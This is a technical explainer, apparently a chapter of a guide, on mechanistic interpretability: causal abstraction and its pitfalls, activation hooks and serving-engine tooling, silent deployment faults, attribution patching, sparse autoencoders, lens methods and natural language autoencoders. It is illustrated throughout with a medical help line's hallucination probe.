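*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes a mathematical language for stating and comparing such claims, and uses it to describe patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders, steering and LIME. A claim in this language consists of a high-level model, which is a simple algorithm that people can follow, and a mapping from each of its variables to some part of the network. The claim holds if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network always lead to the same output.

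The usual change is an interchange intervention. This is patching, except that the algorithm predicts exactly what the output should become.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result at a particular location, and then adds z. The network outputs 6 for (1, 2, 3). The researcher runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the activation at that location into the run on (1, 2, 3), and lets that run finish. If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 9 instead of 3, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

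An output of 12 would rule out many alternatives, but not all of them. With these particular numbers, a location that stored x + z or y + z would also produce 12. Copying from (4, 6, 9) instead tells them apart:

| What the location stores | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| x + z | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
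| y + z | 11 + 1 = 12 | 15 + 1 = 16 |
| z | 6 + 3 = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |

This is why the definition requires a match for every pair of inputs. The 1,000 possible inputs here make a million pairs, but a language model has too many pairs to test them all. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats this share as the degree to which the algorithm faithfully describes the model, which provides a way to measure Jacovi and Goldberg's graded faithfulness.

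Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tried the method on networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of a difficult test set right, and a simpler network got 46%. The BERT network partly matched the logical algorithm the researchers had proposed, but the simpler one did not.

For the help line, a high-level model might have one variable for whether the language model recognises the drug in the question. If it does, it answers, and if it doesn't, it says it doesn't know. The engineer would copy the activation that supposedly holds this variable from a question about ibuprofen into a question about a drug that doesn't exist. If the high-level model is correct, the language model should now answer confidently about the nonexistent drug. A probe that tells real drugs from invented ones makes no such prediction and may be detecting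 information that the language model never uses.

### When almost any model fits

The weak point of causal abstraction is the mapping between variables and neurons. The simplest mapping assigns each variable to its own group of neurons. But information may be spread across many neurons, so researchers usually have a computer search for a suitable mapping, and they have to decide how complicated a mapping to allow.

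Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof relies on assumptions they consider reasonable, chiefly that every layer's activations preserve all the information in the input and that some activation can produce each possible output. Roughly, a powerful enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm, and choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer, so the resulting match is evidence about the mapping rather than the network.

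They then tested this on small language models. In the task, Juana and Kristi find something, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. With a flexible mapping, the proposed algorithm matched in 100% of swaps even when the models had random weights and had learned nothing. With a linear mapping, which can only rotate the activations, the match was close to perfect only after full training. The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, which the researchers compare to extreme overfitting, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

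Allowing only linear mappings is the obvious remedy. In its favour, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite growing evidence that some networks store information non-linearly, so a linear search could miss a real mechanism. *Parasite Features* found that linear mappings can also indicate a mechanism that does not exist.

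For example, suppose an activation holds two numbers. The first records the gender of a sentence's subject, −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and no later layer uses it. The second controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive ones "are". "The man" is (−3, −1) and "the woman" is (3, −1), so the model correctly outputs "is" after both. Suppose also that the mapping treats the sum of the two numbers as a single variable and keeps their difference fixed. The sum is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman. Copying the woman's sum into the man's run gives (0, 2), and the model outputs "are". It looks as if gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features in pretrained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

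Causal abstraction is still the clearest way to state what a mechanistic claim predicts. But a figure like "98% interchange intervention accuracy" means little unless the researcher also states which mappings the search allowed and how well the same search did on a network with random weights.

### The case against fixing definitions early

Agreeing on one definition of each term could help the field, but a definition adopted before the science has settled may commit people to a mistaken theory. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that research on fairness and privacy flourished after those fields formalised their criteria. In interpretability, a buyer in 2024 could reasonably have written a contract that defined a feature as one entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The supplier would still have to deliver that dictionary, even though Google DeepMind had cut back its work on such dictionaries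 by 2025 and Cammarata argued in 2026 that ordinary neurons are mostly understandable as they are.

Barez and colleagues describe the scope and standards of the field as still evolving. ISO published its 2025 document on explainability and interpretability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, as a technical specification, which it uses when a subject is still developing or agreement on a full standard is not yet possible.

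Some researchers would work on practice before definitions. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) focuses on how to run good experiments and largely leaves defining the terms to earlier papers. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest deriving definitions from data, by recording how well many methods help with many real tasks and then looking for the properties that explain the results. That would take a lot of work, since each pairing of a method and a task needs an experiment in a real application.

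Lipton advises anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to fix a specific definition for that claim, which avoids most of this difficulty. The help line can do this today without waiting for the field to agree, and it can use a different definition next year. Claims become longer and harder to compare across papers, but that seems acceptable for a decision about patients.

### A form for stating a claim

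A claim that follows this advice has to identify the thing that the researchers studied, what they did to it, how often the result was wrong, and what the result is for. Suppose the help line's engineer repeated the method of Obeso and colleagues on the help line's own model and got the same error rates. "We found the hallucination feature" would become:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The help line's 70-billion-parameter model, with the exact release of the weights and the system prompt in use |
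| Component | A linear probe on the activations at layer 76 of 80, giving one score per token |
| Data | Names, dates and citations in answers to medical questions; another AI model labelled them by web search, and a human agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels |
| Intervention | None; the engineer read the activations but did not change them |
| Error rates | Catches 65% of invented items and wrongly flags 10% of real ones |
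| Untested conditions | Whole replies, misspelt questions, invented interactions between two real drugs, later versions of the model |
| Decision served | Which replies to check automatically against a drug database |

The entry no longer uses the words "hallucination" and "feature". The manager can see from the intervention field that nobody has tried to switch anything off. To make the stronger claim that something can be switched off, the engineer would have to describe the change, such as subtracting the probe's direction at layer 76, and include the number of invented facts with and without that change under error rates. A claim based on causal abstraction would also need the high-level model and the permitted mappings, which fit under "component".

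The untested conditions are the easiest field to leave incomplete, since nobody can list everything they didn't try. A practical rule is to list every difference between the data and the decision. Here the data consist of single names and dates, but the decision concerns whole replies. A 300-token reply may contain a dozen names and dates, each of which could cause a false alarm. If a good reply contained 12 real items, and each had an independent 10% chance of triggering the probe, the probe would flag 72% of such replies. The engineer should measure the false alarm rate on whole replies before connecting the probe to the database check.

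## Getting access to a model's internals

To use the layer-76 probe as its claim form describes, an engineer must be able to read activations at layer 76 while the help line's model answers patients. The software for this has to read an activation, replace it when an experiment requires it, and leave the model's outputs otherwise unchanged. This is fairly easy on a research machine that handles one question at a time, but much harder on the engines that companies use to answer thousands of people at once. A probe that worked on the research machine can fail on those engines without an error message.

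### Hooks

The usual mechanism is a hook, a function that runs each time a chosen part of the model finishes. In simplified code:

```
function hook(activation):
    save(activation)                        # read
    return activation - 0.5 * direction     # replace

handle = model.layers[76].add_hook(hook)
reply  = model.generate(question)
handle.remove()
```

This hook steers the model. The function can instead return the activation unchanged to read it without steering, or return an activation saved from another run to patch it. The last line matters because a hook left in place changes every later reply.

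*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a working example on Llama 3.1 8B. While the model completes the phrase "The truth is the", a hook sets the values of three neurons in one layer to 10. This inverts the meaning of the output, so that the model produces, for example, "lie" instead of "truth".

Even a hook that only reads can alter the output slightly. Software can merge several operations to run faster, keeping the results between them at high precision. A hook in the middle forces the chip to write the intermediate result to memory, often rounded to 16 bits. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small Qwen model in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. Reading at most points left the output identical to the last bit. The only exceptions were the query and key vectors, which an attention head compares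 to set its weights, and reading those changed the output at 16-bit precision but not at 32-bit.

### Research tools

Researchers rarely write hooks from scratch. TransformerLens, one of the most common libraries, gives every model the same set of named hook points, so code for one model also works on another. Earlier versions reimplemented each model, and support for new ones lagged. Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the April 2026 release instead wraps the version on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and covers about 9,000 models. At launch it could not split a model across several chips, which ruled out the help line's model on ordinary hardware. That model's 70 billion weights take 140 GB at 2 bytes each, and a typical recent data-centre chip holds 80 GB. Larson planned to add multi-chip support within about three months.

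The nnsight library lets researchers write interventions as ordinary code in PyTorch, the software in which most models are written. The same code can run on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded, including one with 405 billion parameters. The researcher sends a description of the experiment and gets back only the requested values. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service because much research used weak models. In their survey of 184 interpretability papers, 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. An engineer without suitable chips could use NDIF to try a probe on invented questions, but should not send real patients' questions to a shared research service. NDIF accepts only users based in the US, according to *Remote Execution*, part of the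 documentation for lmprobe, a library for training probes.

Other tools do narrower jobs. Neuronpedia is a website for browsing features and trying out methods. In October 2026, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) linked to a demonstration on the site that shows which concepts a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model represents at its intermediate layers. Goodfire sells Silico, which includes an agent that plans and runs experiments, according to the company's *Build AI models the way you write software*. *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives the enterprise price as $1,000 per seat per month.

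| Tool | Purpose | Models | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Read, patch and steer with uniform hook names | About 9,000 open models | One chip only at the April 2026 launch |
| nnsight and NDIF | Read, patch and steer, locally or remotely | PyTorch models; up to 405 billion parameters on NDIF | NDIF accepts US-based users only |
| pyvene | Define interventions, including the learned linear mappings used to test causal abstraction | PyTorch models | Its documentation calls NDIF support "under construction" |
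| SAELens | Train and load sparse autoencoders | Open models | Somebody has to train a dictionary for each model |
| Neuronpedia | Look up features in a browser | Models that the site hosts | Of little use for a model the help line has retrained |
| circuit-tracer | Draw a graph of the features behind one output | Models of 1 to 2 billion parameters at its 2025 release | Needs specially trained features for each model |
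| Captum | Attribute an output to inputs or neurons | PyTorch models | Shows what was influential, not how the model used it |
| Silico | Run experiments through an AI agent | All types, by Goodfire's account | Price |

Plain PyTorch hooks and nnsight are the natural choices for developing a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model, but neither is a good way to run the probe on a million replies a day.

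### Why research code does not carry over

The help line would serve its model with an open-source engine such as vLLM or SGLang. These engines are fast because of optimisations that break the assumptions behind ordinary hooks.

At each step, the engine merges tokens from many conversations into one list. A hook might receive 70 activations, 40 from one patient's question and 30 from the newest tokens of 30 other patients' replies. If the hook subtracts a steering vector from all 70, it steers all 31 conversations.

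The engine also records the chip's sequence of operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replays it for each new token. This saves the time needed to launch every operation separately. An ordinary hook is Python code, so it doesn't run during a replay. Turning off CUDA graphs lets the hook run again but slows down the whole model.

Both engines normally compute attention with FlashAttention or similar code, which processes the text in blocks and discards the attention weights as it goes. If a head draws 90% of its input from the word "son", that figure is never written to the chip's main memory, so a hook can't read it.

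The help line's model doesn't fit on one 80 GB chip, so the engine splits each layer across several, and a hook on one chip may capture only part of an activation. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a solution for a trillion-parameter model on eight chips. Goodfire read the residual stream just after the MLP's contribution, where the engine had already combined the parts.

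Finally, the engine caches the results for text it has already processed. If every conversation starts with the same instructions, the engine can process them once, and later conversations produce no activations for them. Caching is riskier with steering, because results cached during a steered conversation could carry the steering into an unsteered one.

Even the residual stream can be stored in an unexpected form. *VERS* (2026), which steers models inside vLLM, notes that the engine stores the stream as two lists of numbers that a hook must add together. In the three-number example from the first section, the residual stream was (2, 1, −1) and the probe scored it 0.88. Suppose vLLM stores it as (1.5, 1, 0) from earlier parts of the model and (0.5, 0, −1) from the latest part. A probe that reads only the second list would give a score of 0.32.

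### Reading and steering inside a fast engine

Several groups now build hooks into the engine instead of attaching them from outside. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) modifies vLLM so that the developer specifies the layer, the position within it and the calculation before the server starts, and the system compiles these into the recording. A table with one bit for each pair of conversation and tool determines which conversations each tool affects, so a probe could run on questions about doses and skip questions about opening hours.

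Yu and colleagues' system, DMI-Lib, only reads activations and doesn't change them. It copies each activation to a separate area of the chip's memory, and another process moves the copies to the computer's main memory while the model keeps running.

| Task | Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Steering one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model (Blum and colleagues) | TransformerLens | 443% more time per token |
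| | nnsight | 154% |
| | OrigaMI | 1.2% |
| Reading seven points in every layer, models of 4 to 14 billion parameters (Yu and colleagues) | nnsight | 54–71% |
| | PyTorch hooks | 34–60% |
| | DMI-Lib | 0.4–6.8% |

The two halves of the table use different baselines. Blum and colleagues compared everything with plain vLLM, so the figure for TransformerLens probably partly reflects its lack of a fast engine. Yu and colleagues used the slower Hugging Face software as their baseline. Both groups were also testing their own systems against other people's. Still, these details can't fully account for gaps this large.

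Blum and colleagues measured an average throughput loss of 1.84% across nine probes and steering methods on models of up to 123 billion parameters. If the help line's servers were already at full capacity, its operator would need to buy about 2% more of them to make up the loss. A probe at a single layer was among the tools that reduced throughput the least.

Sparse autoencoders take more time and memory than probes because their dictionaries are large. One dictionary added 2.6–9.1% to the time per token, and five added 13.5–42.8%. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, five dictionaries took up 11.5 GB on each of four chips, which left the engine less memory for conversations. The engine handled about 35 long requests at once with all five running, and about 50 after the researchers switched them off and freed the memory. For a help line that only needs to flag invented facts, a probe is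 a much better choice if it performs as well.

IBM maintains vLLM Hook, an add-on that reads the layers and steering vectors from a configuration file. Yu and colleagues tested an early version and found that patients would have waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request a second. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 rewrite that keeps the recordings by default, and reports that the remaining overhead is small. The old measurement is therefore weak evidence about the current version.

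Since version 0.18.0, the official vLLM software can also export activations. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the feature builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM could already pass them on. The export feature installs a dummy draft model that stores the activations instead of proposing tokens.

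This feature saves activations only for the prompt, not for the tokens that the model writes. The help line could get the reply's activations by submitting each finished reply, together with its question, as a new prompt. An activation depends only on the token and the text before it, so the second run should reproduce the activations of the first, apart from rounding. The second run requires extra computation and delays the reply, but engines process existing text much faster than they write new text. Goodfire used the same approach to collect training data and processed 14,000 tokens a second on eight chips.

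### Keeping scores instead of activations

At 16-bit precision each number takes 2 bytes, so one activation takes 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes. The help line's model writes 300 million tokens a day. Saving the activations from one layer would take about 4.9 TB a day, and saving them from all 80 would take 393 TB. Patients' questions and the instructions at the start of each conversation would add to this.

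Published figures are consistent with this estimate. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) calculate that 1,500 tokens, or about five help-line replies, take up 1.97 GB in a model of the same shape. Goodfire saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, equal to ten days of help-line replies, and needed about 33 TB after compression.

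Moving the data can become a problem before storing it does. Yu and colleagues tested a model that was processing prompts without writing replies, and found that reading from a small set of points slowed it by 13–32%. Reading from all 325 available points slowed it by 575–726%, because the connection between the chip and main memory could not keep up. When that happens, the software has to pause the model or skip some of the data, and DMI-Lib lets the operator choose which.

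The help line should therefore compute the probe's score during the run and discard the activation. Storing one 2-byte score per token takes 600 MB a day. Some activations are still worth keeping because the engineer will need them to retrain the probe. A random sample of 1 reply in 1,000 takes only 4.9 GB a day for one layer, but would contain about one bad reply. Keeping the activations of every reply that the drug database contradicts would yield far more useful examples.

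### Faults that raise no error

A probe accepts any list of 8,192 numbers and returns a score, even if the list comes from the wrong layer or the wrong model.

| Fault | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer index | The probe works, but a little worse than in development | Compare the activations with a reference run at that layer and its neighbours |
| Different numerical precision | Every score moves slightly, and replies near the threshold switch sides | Repeat the comparison at higher precision |
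| Changed chat template | Scores shift although the visible text is the same | Compare the token numbers before comparing activations |
| Model update | The rate of flags jumps or collapses on the day of the update | Rerun a fixed set of replies with known scores |

It is easy to read the wrong layer because programs number layers differently. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* points out that Hugging Face's list of activations starts with the embedding, so the output of layer 0 is entry 1. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* similarly uses the total number of layers as the index for the last layer's output. The hook in the pseudocode reads the output of `layers[76]`, so an engineer who wants the same activation from vLLM must request index 77. The mistake is hard to notice because each layer only adds to a running total, so neighbouring activations are usually similar.

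Precision problems are harder to diagnose, since a small difference may be harmless rounding or a real bug. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 2 is about 2.016. An engine that adds 0.007 to 2 twice, rounding each time, gets 2, but one that adds the two small numbers together first gets about 2.016. In *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, Bakshi (2025) loaded a model in two ways that should have been equivalent and got different activations and outputs, but did not find out why.

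TransformerLens recommends running both versions at 64-bit precision. If the difference shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, it came from rounding, and if it stays the same size, there is a bug. At that precision, the weights of the help line's model alone would need 560 GB, so a small model from the same family would be a better choice for this check. Rounding matters more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that a tiny error can send a token through different MLPs, which makes the error grow.

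Some research software changes activations on purpose. Older versions of TransformerLens simplified a model's weights by default. In models such as GPT-2, this shifts each activation so that its numbers average zero. The model's predictions stay the same, but (2, 1, −1) becomes roughly (1.33, 0.33, −1.67), and the example probe's score falls from 0.88 to 0.73. A probe trained on activations processed this way needs activations processed the same way in production. Version 3.0 doesn't change the weights unless the user asks for the old behaviour.

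A chat template is the hidden formatting that marks where the patient's message ends and the model's reply begins. If the engineer trained the probe on plain text, or a new release of the serving software adds a second start marker, the model processes different tokens than it did when the probe was trained. Every later activation can then change, even though the patient sees no difference. vLLM's export feature saves the token numbers alongside the activations, so the engineer can easily check for a mismatch.

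Updates to the model are the most dangerous of these faults because the resulting failure can look like an improvement. If an update shifts the activations from (2, 1, −1) to (−1, 1, 2), the probe's score falls from 0.88 to 0.02. The help line would then get almost no flags and might conclude that the new model had stopped inventing facts.

Before each release, the engineer could catch most of these faults by rerunning a fixed set of 200 replies and comparing the token numbers, activations and scores with those saved from development. When the activations disagree, TransformerLens advises comparing them layer by layer to find the first layer that differs. Some change is expected after a model update, so the engineer also needs labelled replies to check whether the probe still separates invented facts from real ones.

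### When the weights are closed

None of these methods work on a model that is available only through a commercial service. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that such services withhold activations and gradients (the quantities that show how a small change to one number would affect the output), although outside assessors sometimes negotiate more access.

The simple methods that the help line should try first would still work, and so would confidence measures if the provider returns the probability of each token. The help line could also ask the same question several times. If the model gives the maximum dose as 800 mg, 1,200 mg and 2,400 mg, at least two of the answers are wrong or omit a condition. But repeated sampling multiplies the cost and misses any invented fact that the model repeats every time.

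Another option is to run the closed model's replies through an open-weight model and apply a probe to that model. This is worth trying because Obeso and colleagues found that their more elaborate probes lost little accuracy on text from other models. The help line would have to run a second large model, and the probe would detect only what the second model represents about the text.

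## Methods that scale to large models

An engineer who can read and replace activations still has to decide which ones to examine. The help line's model has 5,120 attention heads and about 2.3 million neurons, and it computes new activations for every token. Researchers handle this scale by estimating effects instead of measuring them, by learning a dictionary of features, or by having another AI model read the activations or run the experiments. Each method can fail in ways that are hard to notice from its output.

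### Finding the components that matter

Suppose an engineer wants to know which attention heads determine whether the model states a dose for a drug or says it doesn't know. The engineer writes two questions that differ only in the name of the drug. The "clean" question is about ibuprofen, and the "corrupted" one is about a drug that doesn't exist. The metric, M, is the model's score for the token that would begin a dose minus its score for the token that would begin "I don't know".

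With exact patching, the engineer reruns the corrupted question with one head's activation copied from the clean run and records the change in M. Each head needs its own forward pass (one run of the text through all 80 layers), so one pair of questions takes 5,120 passes. Patching neurons takes far more, because each neuron must be patched separately at every token. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put the number of passes at 2.7 billion for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, an older 70-billion-parameter model.

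Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let a be a head's activation in the corrupted run and a′ its activation in the clean run. Close to a, M behaves almost like a straight line, and its slope is the gradient, so

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · (gradient of M at a)

In words, the estimate is the clean activation minus the corrupted activation, times the gradient. If the clean activation is (2, 1, −1), the corrupted one is (0, 1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2, −0.25), the difference is (2, 0, −2) and the estimate is 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. Two forward passes provide the activations of every head, and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training, provides all the slopes. A backward pass costs roughly as much as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about 4 forward passes instead of 5,120. (Kramár and colleagues patch in the other direction,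 from the corrupted run into the clean one, so their formula has the opposite sign and uses the gradient from the clean run.)

The estimate fails where M isn't close to a straight line. Attention weights are a common case, because they flatten out near 0 and 1. When a head divides its attention between two tokens, its weight on one of them is a sigmoid function of its score. Suppose patching raises the score from −6 to 2, and the weight from 0.002 to 0.88. The slope at −6 is about 0.0025, so the estimated change in weight is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, less than a fortieth of the true change.

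Kramár and colleagues describe a second failure, in which a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. If these are 3 and −2.7, the true total is 0.3. Overestimating the second effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.03, and the component drops down the ranking. They fix the first failure by recalculating the attention weights exactly. For the second, they repeat the backward pass with one layer blocked at a time, which would take 80 extra backward passes on the help line's model.

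Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components that mattered most, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The five combinations that tested factual recall, the task most like the help line's, had errors of 42% to 69%. In another task, the head with the seventh-largest true effect ranked 27th by estimated effect. Adding a term for the curvature of M helped in most cases. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the error from 20% to 4% in a task about which of two people receives something, but only from 53% to 49% in factual recall.

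In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) instead measure the errors in a few estimates and use them to correct the others. If exact patching of five heads shows that their estimates were too low by 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, the method adds the median, 0.3, to the estimate for every unmeasured head. On single prompts, this reduced the error by 17–26% in a 9-billion-parameter model. Learning a separate correction for each head from earlier prompts reduced the error in estimates of each head's average effect on factual completion by 75–79%.

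Attribution patching can be useful even when its estimates are poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports that the method was better at finding circuits than an established automated method, although its estimates matched exact patching only weakly (R² = 0.27). But in one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the estimates and exact patching. Engineers should therefore use the estimates to shortlist perhaps the top 100 heads, patch those exactly, and patch random groups of the remaining heads to check whether the shortlist missed anything important.

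These scores also measure each component separately. If the model states a dose only when two heads both carry information about a real drug, copying in the clean activation of only one head changes nothing, so both heads look unimportant.

### Learning a dictionary of features

A list of important heads doesn't show what information they carry. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to find out. It multiplies an activation h by a matrix with one row per feature, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero, which gives the strength of each feature. A second matrix turns the strengths back into an approximation, ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

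loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features. The first section's example rewrote (2, 1, −1) using features with strengths 2 and 1.4. The reconstruction is almost perfect, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is about 0.1 × (2 + 1.4) = 0.34. Leaving out the second feature gives (2, 0, 0), with an error of 2 and a loss of 2.2, so training keeps both features. With λ = 2, the loss is 6.8 with both features and 6 without the second, so training drops the second feature, even if it was the one that marked drug interactions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the loss would be just as low if nobody could make sense of the features.

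A dictionary with 65,536 features for the help line's model has two matrices of 65,536 × 8,192 numbers, or about 1.1 billion parameters. Dictionaries for all 80 layers would have 86 billion, more than the model itself. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. According to DeepMind, the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. The help line would collect that much data in about 280 days if it saved every layer's activations. An organisation of the help line's size should use a published dictionary or train one for a single layer.

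An SAE describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. To describe the computation, researchers train transcoders, which take the same input as an MLP and predict its output using a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of all later MLPs. Substituting transcoders for the MLPs gives a replacement model that computes with features people can label. For a single prompt, an attribution graph records how much each feature contributed to other features and to the answer. For example, if the "Texas" feature has strength 3 and each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the score for "Austin", the link between them has a weight of 1.5.

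The graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer through a different computation. Anthropic's researchers therefore tested their graph for the Dallas question on the original model, Claude Haiku 3.5. When they suppressed "Texas" and inserted a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard this as the best available standard of evidence, although the features still come from the transcoder. They also note that each prompt's graph takes a great deal of human effort.

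The features also need labels. The 80 dictionaries above would contain over 5 million features, so researchers use a language model to write the labels and test them by predicting activity from them, as described earlier. Šekrst and Geld warn that this test cannot distinguish a correct label from one that describes something merely correlated with the feature. For example, the label "drug interactions" could score well for a feature that responds to lists of drug names, then fail on patients' questions that mention only one drug. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) propose using both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes, including its effects through later parts of the model.

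Even with good labels, there is too much to read. If 50 features are active per token, a 300-token reply produces 15,000 feature readings at a single layer. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates – June 2026*, average the activations over a whole message before training the SAE, which would leave about 50 readings. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, but the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the message 77% of the time. They were worse at picking out a message from a set of ten (74% against 95%) because averaging loses specific words, which for the help line would include drug names.

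### Reading words from an activation

The logit lens takes an activation from an intermediate layer, scores every token as the model does after its last layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It works well near the end of the model but often fails earlier, because earlier layers can store the same information in different directions. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the final layer stores "dose" in the first while layer 40 stores it in the second. If the activation at layer 40 is (0, 2), the logit lens gives "dose" a score of 0 even though the activation contains it.

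The Jacobian lens corrects for this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) measures how a small change to an activation would affect the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones. The result is a matrix of gradients, called a Jacobian. Averaging it over token positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by that matrix translates it into the final layer's terms. In the small example, the matrix would swap the two numbers, turning (0, 2) into (2, 0). When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

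Reading an activation takes almost no computation once the matrices exist. *U-Space* (2026) notes that the matrices are specific to one version of a model, so the help line would have to recompute them after an update. The lens also finds only single-token concepts, and many drug names take several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one attempt to remove that limit.

Gurnee and colleagues found the readings noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The lens itself caused part of this problem. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, simplified the backward pass so that errors accumulate less. When a question mentioned sushi, their version showed "Japan" at layer 2 instead of layer 14. It had no advantage on the smallest models they tried, and its advantage was greatest on the largest model,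 which has 284 billion parameters. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in October 2026, improves the lens in another way, by grouping similar activations, computing a Jacobian for each group, and combining the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. On their tests it revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

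*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the plain logit lens did better than the J-Lens at all 11 layers tested. The experiment used at most 150 texts instead of 1,000, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Turning an activation into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text, so it can express ideas that a list of words can't, such as "the user is probably asking for a child". It consists of a verbalizer, which writes the description, and a reconstructor, which reconstructs the activation from it. Both start as copies of the model under study. Like an SAE, an NLA learns by reconstructing activations, but it uses English instead of a dictionary of features.

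Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable if it began from plain copies, since the verbalizer had never received an activation as input and wrote nonsense. They first gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, pieces of text cut off at random points, and asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The main training repeats these steps:

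1. Collect a batch of activations from one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the model (layer 53 for the help line), and scale them all to the same length.
2. Insert each activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and sample several descriptions of it.
3. Give each description to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the chosen one, and let it predict the activation.
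4. Calculate the squared distance between the prediction and the original.
5. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce that distance.
6. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the distance as the reward, so that descriptions which led to better predictions become more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the summaries.

Step 6 requires reinforcement learning because the verbalizer chooses separate words, and gradients from the reconstructor can't pass back through those choices. For example, scaling (2, 1, −1) to length 1 gives about (0.82, 0.41, −0.41). Suppose the reconstructor predicts (0.8, 0.6, 0) from the verbalizer's description "a parent asking about a dose" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) from its description "a recipe". The rewards are about −0.20 and −2.16, so training favours the first description.

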